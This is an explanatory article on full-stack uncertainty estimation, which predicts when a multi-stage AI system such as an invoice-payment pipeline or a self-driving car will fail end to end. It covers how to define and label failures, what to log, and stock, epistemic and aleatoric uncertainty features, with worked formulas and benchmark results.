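# Full-stack uncertainty estimation: predicting when a whole AI system will fail

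## What it means to estimate the uncertainty of a whole system

Full-stack uncertainty estimation means estimating, for each case an AI system handles, how likely the whole system is to fail at its purpose. The practical aim is to call in a person when that risk is high. The term "full-stack" comes from software, where it describes work on every layer of a product. A system is all the models, software and devices that together serve one purpose. A stage is one part of the system that takes an input and passes on a result. In a self-driving car, the stages include the cameras, the model that labels what is in the picture, the model that predicts where other cars will go, and the planner that steers.

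Most research on uncertainty in machine learning deals with a single model and its output rather than a whole system. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the goal as training systems that "know what they don't know". For example, a model that reads X-rays might return "fracture, 93%". That number is useful if about 93 in 100 of the diagnoses given 93% confidence are correct. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration.

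Engineers use uncertainty estimates to decide what should happen next. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends calling on people only when a model's confidence is low, because human knowledge is expensive. It also recommends stopping the pipeline when an unsure model faces a risky task. *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that help run computer systems. Its framework measures the uncertainty of each prediction at run time, rejects unreliable predictions and falls back on a safe strategy.

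All of this helps determine whether a model's output is right, but the owner of a system usually wants to know whether the car will arrive without hitting anything, or whether the supplier will receive the right amount of money. An end-to-end failure is a case in which the system as a whole does not achieve its purpose, whichever stage is at fault.

### An invoice-paying system

Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices in three stages. A text reader turns each scanned page into characters, a field extractor picks out the supplier, order number and amount, and an order matcher finds the matching purchase order and pays the invoice. In this invented example, each stage makes errors on 2% of the invoices, or 200, and about 500 of the 10,000 payments are wrong.

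Each stage is right 98% of the time, yet the company still gets one payment in twenty wrong. The 500 wrong payments are fewer than the 600 stage errors because some errors fall on the same invoice and others do no harm. Someone buying the stages separately would see three respectable accuracy figures but couldn't tell from them how many payments would be wrong.

Knowing the overall 5% would not help the accounts department much either. Its clerks cannot recheck 10,000 invoices. To choose which few hundred to check, they need a risk estimate for each invoice before payment.

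### How stage errors and system failures come apart

The clearest case is an early error that the last stage cannot detect. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, cites a crash in which a car's perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. The error passed to the motion planner and, by the paper's account, led to the first death involving an assisted driving system. Driving on would have been a sensible plan if the road ahead had been open, so a confidence score for the plan alone would probably have given no warning.

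The same thing can happen with invoices. The text reader misreads order 4417 as 4411, and the company happens to have an open order 4411 with the same supplier for a similar amount. The matcher finds an exact match and returns a high score, which is correct for the text it received, but the payment is still wrong.

Many stage errors do no harm. McAllister and colleagues point out that a perception model trained in isolation might put as much effort into outlining the clouds as into identifying the vehicle immediately ahead, yet a car can drive well even if it outlines the clouds badly. Similarly, the text reader in an invoice-processing system may garble the supplier's slogan, which no later stage uses. An alarm tied to the reader's score would still send that invoice to a clerk.

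However, an error that was harmless on past cases may still cause a failure on a later one. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, describe a mobile recycling app that combines several models with input from the user. A slight decline in the first vision model's performance may go unnoticed because it has little effect on the user's next step, until the app fails completely on an uncommon image.

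How much a stage's uncertainty matters also depends on the design around it. *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* (2020) uses a probabilistic model to compare two designs for driving software, one made of separate components and one end-to-end. Noise in the estimated distance to objects affected planning less in the component-based design up to a noise level of about 0.7, above which the end-to-end design was more resilient. This crossover came at a lower noise level when the calculation also increased the uncertainty from gaps in the models' training. The 0.7 figure shouldn't be relied on because it comes from a calculation rather than a road test, but the comparison does show that the same uncertain distance estimate can carry different risks in different designs.

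Finally, the stages may each work as specified but not fit together. The recycling team used an off-the-shelf vision model and a well-established generator of synthetic images, and had already validated most of the parts in other projects. Lavin and colleagues nevertheless report that many challenges arise when teams combine independently developed and validated components, and they warn about poorly defined borders between them. They give little detail about what went wrong, so the example here comes from the invoice system.

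A German supplier bills 1.250 euros, using a point to separate the thousands. The text reader copies the characters correctly, and the field extractor passes the amount on as written, as its specification requires. The matcher follows the English convention, so it reads the amount as 1.25 euros, treats it as a part payment and pays it. No stage registers any uncertainty, so combining the stages' uncertainty estimates would not catch the problem. A record of which payments went wrong would catch it, if the record included each invoice's country or number format.

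### Stock, epistemic and aleatoric features

One way to estimate the risk of end-to-end failure is to train a failure predictor, a separate model whose inputs, called features, are measurements from the system's stages. It helps to sort the features by where the uncertainty comes from and by the resources needed to obtain them.

A stock feature is a quantity that a stage already produces during normal operation, such as a raw confidence score, a count or a running time. In a camera-based system, one example is the score an object detector gives the label "pedestrian". *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) cites work by Hendrycks and Gimpel that used a model's softmax output in this way. The softmax function turns a classifier's raw scores into shares that sum to one. Stock features take almost no extra work to obtain, but raw scores can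 be misleading. Lavin and colleagues note that subtle changes in the data after deployment can leave models overconfident.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it. For a camera, an example is a street layout unlike any in the training pictures. McAllister and colleagues treat epistemic uncertainty as a measure of familiarity, or how close a new context is to those the model has seen. Obtaining an epistemic feature usually takes extra work. One method they mention is to run the network several times on the same picture, with different parts switched off at random each time, which gives a spread of answers.

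Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. McAllister and colleagues give the example of an over-exposed image. More training images would not recover the detail lost to glare. According to *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (2021), good enough training data and the best model configuration could in theory avoid epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty would remain. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021) allows that collecting additional features could reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so calling it "irreducible", as some authors do, goes slightly too far. For example, a second sensor that glare does not affect could provide such features.

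In the invoice system, the text reader's raw score and the number of fields found are stock features. A page layout missing from the field extractor's training data should increase an epistemic feature, and a coffee stain over the total should increase an aleatoric one. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. The company can train the extractor on more layouts, but for the stain it has to ask the supplier for a clean copy.

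*Position*, a paper by Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando for the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric leaves out uncertainty about the domain, and that any meaningful analysis must cover all three together. The objection has some force for anyone who wants a complete theory of a model's uncertainty. It matters less for a failure predictor, which can use any feature that helps separate failures from successes, whatever its label. It would matter more if the company used the labels to choose a remedy.

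A separate model can also be used to predict the failures of a single model. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks* trains a "meta-learner" to score the risk that one model's prediction is wrong, then splits the score into parts for the limits of the model, noise in the data and shifts in the data. Full-stack estimation instead uses features from every stage of the system and learns from the final outcome. For a system that pays invoices, the label would be whether the payment was right, even if the only features that predicted an error came from the text reader two stages earlier.

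### Where the idea comes from

In 2017, McAllister and colleagues proposed estimating the uncertainty of a self-driving car's whole system. They argued that keeping each component's errors within tolerance is not enough, because errors accumulate. Each component should therefore be able to accept the uncertainty of the component before it and pass on the uncertainty of its own output. Engineers would then combine these into a measure of "overall system uncertainty" that the car could use to make safe decisions. McAllister and colleagues preferred to do this with Bayesian deep learning, which combines neural networks with probability theory so that a network returns a range of possible answers and their probabilities.

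They illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical junction. An oncoming car is about to turn across the path of the self-driving car, and the perception stage detects it but misses its indicator and that it is in the turning lane. If perception passes on only its best guess, the prediction stage has no reason to expect a turn. If it passes on probabilities, the prediction stage can work out the chance that the other car will block the road, and the decision stage can act on that chance and avoid the crash, even though perception may have made the same mistake.

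The 2017 paper is a research agenda and reports no test of a complete pipeline, though its argument is attractive. According to the paper, most research did not consider uncertainty beyond the perception stage, and no known work on scene prediction took uncertain inputs. A system could in principle pass samples of the perception stage's possible outputs to later stages, but the paper considers this of limited use in real-time systems.

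Soon afterwards, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) took a more direct approach. It trained a model to predict when a driving model would fail, so that the car could alert the human driver to take over. The predictor learned from examples of the driving model's failures and did not need a theory of how uncertainty moves from stage to stage. The paper reports that such failures could be "learned and predicted quite accurately". This is encouraging, but the predictor covered one driving model, not a chain of separately built stages.

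The theory of whole-system uncertainty advanced slowly. Aravantinos and Schlicht, who worked in the car industry, complained in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that researchers often cited safety as the reason for estimating uncertainty but seldom explained the connection. In 2021 Lavin and colleagues, who were adapting spacecraft engineering's readiness levels to machine learning, wrote that measuring uncertainty at the input, the model's output and the final decision worked sufficiently well for simple systems. For complex systems, they wrote, nobody yet had a principled and general way to pass errors and uncertainties through the software, hardware, data and people involved.

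*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives two reasons why the problem has been neglected. Few real-world datasets include uncertainties for their inputs, and each chain of models is so specific to its application that no broad scientific community studies it. The second reason seems harder to overcome, since a research group that solves the problem for recycling may not have solved it for invoices.

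Later work has proposed methods but has not settled whether any of them is general. In *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024) claimed that no previous work had estimated the uncertainty of an AI-augmented system while accounting for how errors propagate through it. Claims of novelty are often overstated, but this one would have been hard to make in a mature field. They built a simulator and tried it on two case studies. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) covers workflows in which AI agents pass work to one another, and scales each agent's skill by the quality of its input. But even its rule for combining several inputs depends on the task. A safety check that requires every test to pass is only as good as its weakest part, while a recommendation that blends two signals uses a weighted average.

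### The order of the work

A full-stack estimate starts with deciding what counts as a failure in the system's final output. The invoice company, for instance, has to decide whether a correct payment made two weeks late is a wrong payment. It then has to label past invoices with their outcomes. Next, it measures the uncertainty at each stage, using formulas that depend on whether the stage returns a category, a number or text.

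The company can use those measurements to calculate a failure risk for each invoice from the error rates of the stages, which requires assumptions about how errors combine, or it can train a failure predictor on the labelled invoices. Both methods are harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because the agent may choose its own next step and the stages can then change from case to case.

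Once each invoice has a risk, the company needs a threshold, the risk above which it flags an invoice. If the threshold is too low, clerks get more correct invoices than they can handle, and if it is too high, wrong payments go out. Passing a flagged invoice to a clerk, a step known as handover, only helps if the clerk has the time and information to do better than the system did. For as long as the system runs, the company also has to keep testing whether the predicted risks match how often invoices actually fail, because suppliers redesign their invoices and vendors update their text readers. Either change can cause distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was built on and those it now processes. Invoices that the predictor rates at 2% may then fail far more often.

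## Defining failure and collecting cases labelled with it

To label past cases for a failure predictor, people first need a test, based on the system's purpose, that has an answer for every case. The invoice system exists to pay suppliers what the company owes them, so a workable test is whether it paid the right supplier the right amount for the right order, only once and by the due date.

Gauthier Melançon had to write two such tests for her 2019 master's thesis, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Systems*, which introduced the name "full-stack uncertainty model". One was for the supply chain of the tyre maker Michelin. A failure was a week in which the service level (the share of orders ready on time) for one type of tyre at one distribution centre fell below Michelin's target. She measured this at the warehouse, so a lorry breaking down while delivering to a garage did not count.

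Her other system read completed forms with a chain of models and hand-written rules. An extracted field counted as a failure if it had at least one wrong character. To get labels, her team ran 720 forms of three types through the system and compared the results with text that annotators had entered by hand. About 18% of the extractions failed. She notes that some users might not mind text that is one or two characters off. Such errors would be fine in a street name but not in an invoice total.

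Both tests give a yes or a no, which is easy to train on but loses information. A week just below Michelin's target gets the same label as a week with no tyres. The invoice company would do better to record each payment's error in euros and its delay in days, and apply the cut-off afterwards. If the accounts department later decides that three days' delay is acceptable, it can relabel the old invoices without checking them again.

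Driving research has produced several graded outcomes. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* scores the driving model by the gap between its manoeuvre and the one the human driver made. Every recorded drive supplies such a score, but a large gap may be harmless, since there can be two safe ways round a parked van. Bajcsy, in *System-Level Anomalies*, a set of lecture slides, shows two wrong predictions of another road user's path. They are equally far from the truth, but only one of them leads to a bad decision. She measures the difference by regret:

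regret = reward of the best decision in hindsight − reward of the decision made

Regret is zero if the car would have done the same thing with a perfect prediction. To calculate regret, someone has to define the reward and assume that other people would have behaved the same way whatever the car did.

### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, all of which most people would call mistakes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error, and it is dormant until it produces one.

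For the German invoice for 1.250 euros, the fault is the matcher's rule that a point marks decimals, which can lie dormant for years while the invoices are English. The error is the value 1.25 in the matcher's memory, and the failure is the payment of 1.25 euros. When the text reader turns order 4417 into 4411, the error is just as clear, but the fault is harder to identify. Perhaps the training data had too few smudged sevens. Engineers need to know the fault to repair the reader, but a failure predictor can work without knowing it.

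The chain also repeats from stage to stage. According to *A Survey on Resilience in the IoT* (2021), the failure of one component may appear as an external fault to the next. The text reader fails when it passes on 4411, but the company loses nothing until the money leaves. Avižienis and colleagues explain that some errors never get that far because the system never uses the faulty part of its state (the garbled slogan, for instance) or overwrites it in time.

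Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is meant to do, even where that differs from the written specification. The German payment therefore counts as a failure even though the field extractor met its specification. This definition can make failures "subjective and disputable", as they put it. *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (2022) makes a similar point about complex robots, whose exact limits of correct behaviour are sometimes impossible to determine. An easy precaution is to have two clerks label the same few hundred invoices separately. If they disagree about 3% of them, a measured failure rate of 5% depends partly on the clerks' judgement.

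The vocabulary varies. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which errors include human mistakes and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, so errors precede faults rather than following them. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, warn that "error" has another meaning in machine-learning theory, where it can be the distance between the function a model has learned and the best one available. Anyone merging logs from two teams should check what each team recorded as an "error".

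### Where labels come from

For self-driving cars, the most convenient label is a takeover, also called a disengagement, in which a person or a safety mechanism switches off automated driving. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues trained a predictor on recorded takeovers in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*. The Technical University of Munich's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* says that collecting such data takes "no extra effort".

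A takeover by an operator records only that a person stepped in. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulated what Waymo's cars would have done if their operators had not taken over. In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulated car touched nothing, so labelling every takeover as an avoided collision would almost always be wrong. This figure understates how often takeovers point to failures, because Waymo counted every exit from automated mode, whatever the reason, and a car can also fail without touching anything. The simulator was also Waymo's own. Still, avoided collisions were so rare that takeovers make poor failure labels unless someone sorts them first.

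Counting takeovers also misses any failure that the operator does not anticipate. Takeovers can become less frequent because the car's software improved or because operators grew used to trusting it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that the trend in takeovers per mile is useful for planning but should not be the basis of safety decisions.

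An audit, in which someone checks finished cases against the facts, gives better labels. If the company audits 500 randomly chosen invoices, it should find about 25 wrong payments. But it gets no labels for the other 9,500, and auditors make mistakes too. When Gauthier Melançon looked at extractions that her predictor had rated as safe but that were labelled as wrong, a fair proportion were labelling mistakes. In the worst case the annotator had typed a year with five digits, and in the next two the label ended with a stray space. She could not say how common such mistakes were, because finding out would have meant rechecking every form.

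Complaints take no effort to collect, but they underreport some kinds of failure. A supplier who is owed 1,250 euros and receives 1.25 will complain, but one who is paid twice may not, so a predictor trained only on complaints would learn to rate overpayments as safe.

Simulation can produce failures that nobody would allow on a real road, and as many as the budget permits, but it misses failures caused by anything the simulated world leaves out. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a pilot run in which a car braked and a standard driver model controlled the car behind it. The run produced no collisions because the driver model kept very large gaps. The main test used a range of simulated drivers, from timid to aggressive.

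Researchers may also discard some simulated failures. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) reruns each simulation from just before the failure and keeps the failure only if a different plan could have prevented it. This makes sense for improving a planner, but labels for end-to-end failure should also include crashes that were unavoidable by that point, since a warning several seconds earlier might have prevented them.

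The remaining method is to inject faults, for example by blurring scans or swapping digits, and record whether the payment is still correct. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) points out that real faults can go unnoticed for some time because the system tolerates them, so testing which faults it tolerates is useful. But engineers can inject only the faults they think of, and a team that has never seen a German invoice won't think of the decimal point. The engineers also choose how often each fault occurs, so if they blur half of the test scans, the resulting failure rate doesn't show how often the system fails in normal use.

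### Rare failures

The number of cases needed is the number of failures wanted divided by the failure rate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, collecting 100 failures takes about 100 / 0.001 = 100,000 cases. The invoice system needs only 2,000 invoices because its failure rate is 5%. But if misread German amounts cause one wrong payment in every 1,000 invoices, collecting 100 examples of that failure takes 100,000 invoices.

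Gauthier Melançon had this problem even though 18% of extractions failed. Some fields on her forms had very few errors, and her predictor learned the format of postcodes less well than in an earlier experiment with fewer fields. *DRARL* (2025), which tries to use takeovers to improve driving software, likewise finds that takeovers are usually too rare to form a large dataset.

For the most serious failures, the number of test miles needed becomes impractical. Zhao and colleagues give a target of one fatal event in 10 billion miles. To be 95% confident of meeting it from failure-free driving alone, a company would need about 30 billion miles. A car whose fatality rate was exactly at the target would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatality. With a failure probability p per mile and n miles, that means (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n of about 3/p.

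The company could audit the 500 invoices that look most suspicious and one in 20 of the other 9,500, which takes 975 checks instead of 10,000. When it estimates failure rates, it would count each audited invoice from the second group 20 times. Developers can also train a predictor on near misses. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) grades simulated drives by the smallest time left before a collision, so that zero is a crash and a small margin is a near-crash. This supplies more examples, but a predictor trained on them estimates the risk of a near-crash, which may have different causes from a crash. Some other methods need no examples of failure.

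### Delayed outcomes

Suppose 200 of the 500 wrong payments are discovered within a month and the other 300 take up to three months, because suppliers reconcile their accounts quarterly. After one month, the failure rate in the log is 2%, but the true rate is 5%. Anyone who trains a predictor then and treats every invoice without a complaint as a success mislabels 300 failures.

The simple remedy is to mark recent invoices as "not yet known" and leave them out until the three months have passed. But the training data are then always three months old. If the vendor replaces the text reader in June, the company has no complete set of labels for the new version until September.

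At Michelin the delay was shorter and came from the task itself. Gauthier Melançon's model made its predictions on a Monday for the week starting 14 days later, so the outcome was known three weeks after the prediction.

### Outcomes that an intervention hides

Correcting the failures that an alarm catches removes evidence that the alarm was right. Suppose it flags 400 of the 10,000 invoices, and 240 of these would have led to wrong payments. Clerks correct all 240, but 260 wrong payments from unflagged invoices still go out. A log of final payments then shows a failure rate of 2.6% instead of 5%, and no failures among the flagged invoices, although 60% of them would have failed. A predictor retrained on this log could learn that coffee stains and unfamiliar layouts are signs of a safe invoice. Labelling all 400 flagged invoices as failures would also be wrong, because 160 of them were fine.

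For invoices, the best solution is to let the system finish its run without sending the money. The log then records both the payment the system would have made and the one the clerk approved. Some clerks should work without seeing the system's proposal, since people tend to accept a plausible figure already on the screen.

If a dry run is impossible but mistakes cost little and can be reversed, the company can let a random tenth of the flagged cases through unaided. Of 40 such invoices, about 24 should fail. The sample is small, so the measured failure rate could easily fall between 45% and 75%, but that is enough to show the flagged invoices are not safe. If the company tries this only on invoices under 100 euros, the result applies only to those.

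In the last three weeks of Michelin's trial, its planners changed stock targets in response to the predictions, affecting 23% of the sales volume in that channel. Because Michelin had no equivalent of a dry run, nobody could observe whether those tyres would have run short without the changes.

With cars, letting a flagged case continue could kill someone, so the unaided run has to be simulated. Schwall and colleagues started from the car's position, speed and sensor recordings at the moment of takeover, let the driving software carry on, and checked whether the simulated car overlapped with anyone else's recorded position. An overlap could be misleading because the recorded road users did not react to the simulated car. For example, if the software would have braked for a pedestrian and the operator did not, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the simulated car, a collision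 its driver would probably have avoided. In such cases they replaced the recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve.

This produced 29 simulated contacts in addition to the 18 real ones. A log of only real contacts would have missed more than 60% of the 47. The simulated contacts are less certain because the model gives a single response to each situation, and a driver who responds slightly more slowly can turn a near miss into a contact.

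### What to log

The company will want to test features that nobody has thought of yet, so it should store enough data from each case to compute them later. For the invoice system, that means storing roughly the following.

| Part of the system | What to store for each invoice |
|---|---|
| Text reader | Scanned page, characters read, score for each character |
| Field extractor | Text received, fields found and their scores, fields left empty |
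| Order matcher | Fields received, open orders at that moment, score for each candidate, order chosen |
| Payment and review | Proposed payment, final payment, whether the alarm flagged it, any change by a clerk, later corrections |

Every entry also needs the invoice number, the stage's version and settings, and its start and finish times. The times are needed because a feature may use only information that was available when the system made the payment. If a supplier's record is marked "disputed" a month later, a predictor trained on that note will look excellent during training but fail in use.

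The software version matters for a similar reason. Schwall and colleagues replayed each takeover with the software that was in the car at the time, because their newest version already incorporated lessons from those takeovers and could have given misleading results.

Incomplete records limited Gauthier Melançon's predictions. Michelin had not archived its forecasts for each tyre at each distribution centre, or the amount of stock not yet promised to a customer, so she had to leave out data that she believed would have helped. The form reader's programming interfaces gave her only the field name, the extracted text and one model's confidence score. She also removed every case in which the system returned no text, because none of her features could describe an empty answer. The invoice company can't remove those cases, because a clerk should see any invoice with no total. For empty answers,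 she suggested counting the dark pixels near the field, which requires keeping the scan.

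## Measuring uncertainty at each stage

Once the company has its logs, it can turn each past invoice into a row of features. A builder would normally start with the stock features and add epistemic and aleatoric ones only where they catch failures that the stock features miss.

### Stock features

When a stage picks from a list of possible answers, it usually gives each answer a probability. The text reader, for example, spreads a total of 1 over the ten digits when it reads the last digit of an order number. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes three ways of reducing such a list to a single number:

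chance of error = 1 − p₁

margin = p₁ − p₂

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here p₁ is the highest probability, p₂ is the second highest, and the sum in the third line has one term for each possible answer. Entropy is in bits here. It is 0 if the reader assigns all the probability to one digit and about 3.3 if it assigns equal probability to all ten.

The three measures can disagree. Suppose that on one invoice the reader gives 7 a probability of 0.55, 1 a probability of 0.40 and 4 the remaining 0.05. On another it gives 7 the same 0.55 but spreads the rest evenly over the other nine digits. The chance of error is 0.45 both times. The first invoice looks more doubtful by margin (0.15 against 0.50) but less doubtful by entropy (1.22 bits against 2.42). A clerk could probably settle the first by glancing at the page, but the digit on the second may be illegible. All three measures take almost no time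 to compute, so the company may as well keep them.

An invoice has hundreds of characters, so the company also has to decide how to summarise their scores. If 599 characters score 0.99 and one digit of the order number scores 0.40, the average is still 0.989. The lowest score within the order number and the amount is a better feature, because it would be 0.40 here and isn't affected by irrelevant text such as the supplier's slogan.

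Other standard features don't require probabilities. The field extractor can report how many fields it found, and the order matcher can report how many open orders nearly matched. A retry usually means the first attempt failed some check. Running time can also be informative. If a matcher that normally takes 40 milliseconds takes 900, it may have searched through many poor candidates. It may also have been waiting for a busy server, so the log should include the server's load.

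All of these features can miss a confident mistake. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives the example of a model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer, which people may then accept without question. A low confidence score is also ambiguous, because it can result from an illegible digit or from a typeface that was not in the reader's training data.

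### Epistemic features

The most direct way to find out what a model has not learned is to train several copies and see where they disagree. The copies start from different random settings and see the training data in a different order, so they tend to agree on familiar pages and disagree on unfamiliar ones. This method is called a deep ensemble, and Gillis and Trappenberg call it the gold standard. Five copies take about five times as much compute to train and run as one.

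For a stage that returns a number, the usual measure of disagreement is the standard deviation. If four extractors read a total as 1,250 euros and the fifth reads 125, the standard deviation is 450 euros. For misread amounts, the share of extractors that disagree (here one in five) may be the better feature, because losing a zero changes the standard deviation far more than losing the cents, even though each is a single misreading.

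Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, can estimate uncertainty from repeated runs of a single trained model. The company still pays for every run, and the network must have dropout built in. A variant that needs less computation shares most of the network and duplicates only its last layer, though Gillis and Trappenberg find that complete, separately trained networks give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

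Distance from the training data takes a single run. The network turns each page into a list of numbers, z, and the builder measures how far z lies from the average of the training pages, μ. The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for how much the training pages vary in each direction, which the matrix Σ records:

distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

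If pages often vary in length but the total is usually in the same place, an unusual position counts for more than an unusual length. But a single average can mislead. If half the training pages are one-line receipts and half are dense tables, a page halfway between them may be close to the average, μ, yet unlike anything the model has seen.

A more serious weakness of ensembles is that copies trained on the same pages can make the same mistake. If the amount due always stood next to the word "Total" in the training data, all five extractors will agree on the wrong figure when a supplier prints "Total" above a deduction for a deposit. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, found this problem to be common. They tested 17 methods on 13 datasets that they built with real inputs and artificial outcomes, so that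 they could calculate the true uncertainty. Most methods followed the spread of plausible answers more closely than the model's expected error, and so missed its bias. The tests used tables of numbers rather than scanned pages, but shared training data can cause shared mistakes in either.

Disagreement between copies of a model may become less useful as the model gets larger. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes "epistemic collapse", in which the estimate of epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the network grows. A company that replaces its extractor with a much larger one should therefore check whether copies of the new extractor still disagree on unfamiliar layouts.

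### Aleatoric features

A model that returns a number can also learn to predict how noisy that number is. The builder gives the network a second output, σ², and trains it to minimise

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

where y is the correct value and μ is now the model's prediction. A large σ² reduces the penalty for a big error, but the second term makes it costly to predict noise everywhere. The best σ² for a given kind of input is the average squared error on inputs of that kind. According to *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, most methods that read uncertainty directly from a network's outputs target aleatoric uncertainty, while dropout and ensembles typically approximate the epistemic kind.

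The extra output adds almost no running time, but it requires retraining the model. σ² is unreliable on pages unlike the training data. It also includes errors from a poorly fitted μ, which better training would have removed.

Ordinary software can measure a scan's resolution, contrast and sharpness in milliseconds, without a model. These measurements work best when taken around the fields that matter, because a coffee stain over the total barely changes the average contrast of the page. They miss ambiguity in the document's content, such as two order numbers on a sharp scan of an invoice.

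The builder can also alter the input slightly and see whether the answer changes. The company might make four copies of a scan, with one rotated by one degree, one brightened, one shifted and one shrunk a little, then read the amount from each copy and the original. If two of the five amounts differ from the most common one, the feature is 0.4. This takes five runs and needs no access to the model's internals. But the model may misread a blot as the same digit every time, and an unstable answer can come from a gap in the training data as easily as from a poor scan.

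### Splitting entropy into two parts

A standard formula goes further and divides the uncertainty of an ensemble into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) gives a version for a finite set of models, in which simple averages are enough:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

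The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy measures how unsure the models are individually, and researchers commonly treat it as aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information measures how much the models disagree, and they treat it as epistemic uncertainty. In practice, a program calculates the total uncertainty and subtracts the average entropy to get the mutual information.

Suppose two text readers must decide whether a digit is a 7 or a 1. If both assign a 50% probability to each digit, their averaged prediction is also 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each reader's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.

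Now suppose one reader gives 99/1 and the other gives 1/99. Their average is again 50/50, and the total is again 1 bit. But each reader's own entropy is only

−(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits

so the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. The total is the same in both cases, but in the first neither reader can tell the digits apart, and in the second each is nearly certain and one must be wrong.

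If both readers give 99/1 and the digit is a 1, the total uncertainty is 0.08 bits and the mutual information is 0. The formula uses only the predictions, so it can't detect a mistake that all the models share.

The labels can also be wrong. In German handwriting, a 1 often has a long upstroke that makes it look like an English 7. Two readers trained only on English pages might both give such a digit 50/50. Their uncertainty is entirely aleatoric by the formula, even though training them on some German pages would remove it. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a "modeling convention" and note that the same variation can fall under either label, depending on the type of model and the features it uses.

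### Tests of the split

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, NeurIPS 2024) tests how well aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate in practice. It covers nineteen methods, twelve of which produce the range of predictions that the formula needs to estimate each part.

None of the twelve methods produced two properly separate estimates. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between each method's two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 would mean that both put the photographs in exactly the same order. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, the correlation was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods. A second formula for splitting the uncertainty gave similar results.

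Some of this overlap comes from the data. ImageNet has fewer training examples of ambiguous pictures, so models also know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues used the second formula to estimate that the unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier. The high correlations therefore seem to come mainly from the formulas.

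That pair is promising, but the Mahalanobis method, which was the best at detecting distorted photographs, was also the only one trained to detect distortions of exactly that severity. Its lead disappeared at the next level of severity. Another distance-based method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, came last, although Gillis and Trappenberg rate it as top-tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs with little compute. Rankings may not carry over between datasets, since the order of the methods differed substantially between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 on nine of the benchmark's thirteen tasks. The invoice company should test a distance feature on its own pages before relying on either assessment.

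Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were mediocre throughout. Mucsányi and colleagues took the true aleatoric uncertainty of a photograph to be the disagreement among the people who had labelled it. Almost every method's estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.37 and 0.46 with that disagreement. Nobody knows the highest achievable correlation, but the differences between methods suggest room for improvement.

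The results for predicting wrong answers are more encouraging for anyone on a small budget, because most methods in the benchmark scored within 0.014 of an ordinary classifier. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On ImageNet, the AUROC stayed almost constant as heavier distortions drove accuracy below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 it fell along with accuracy.

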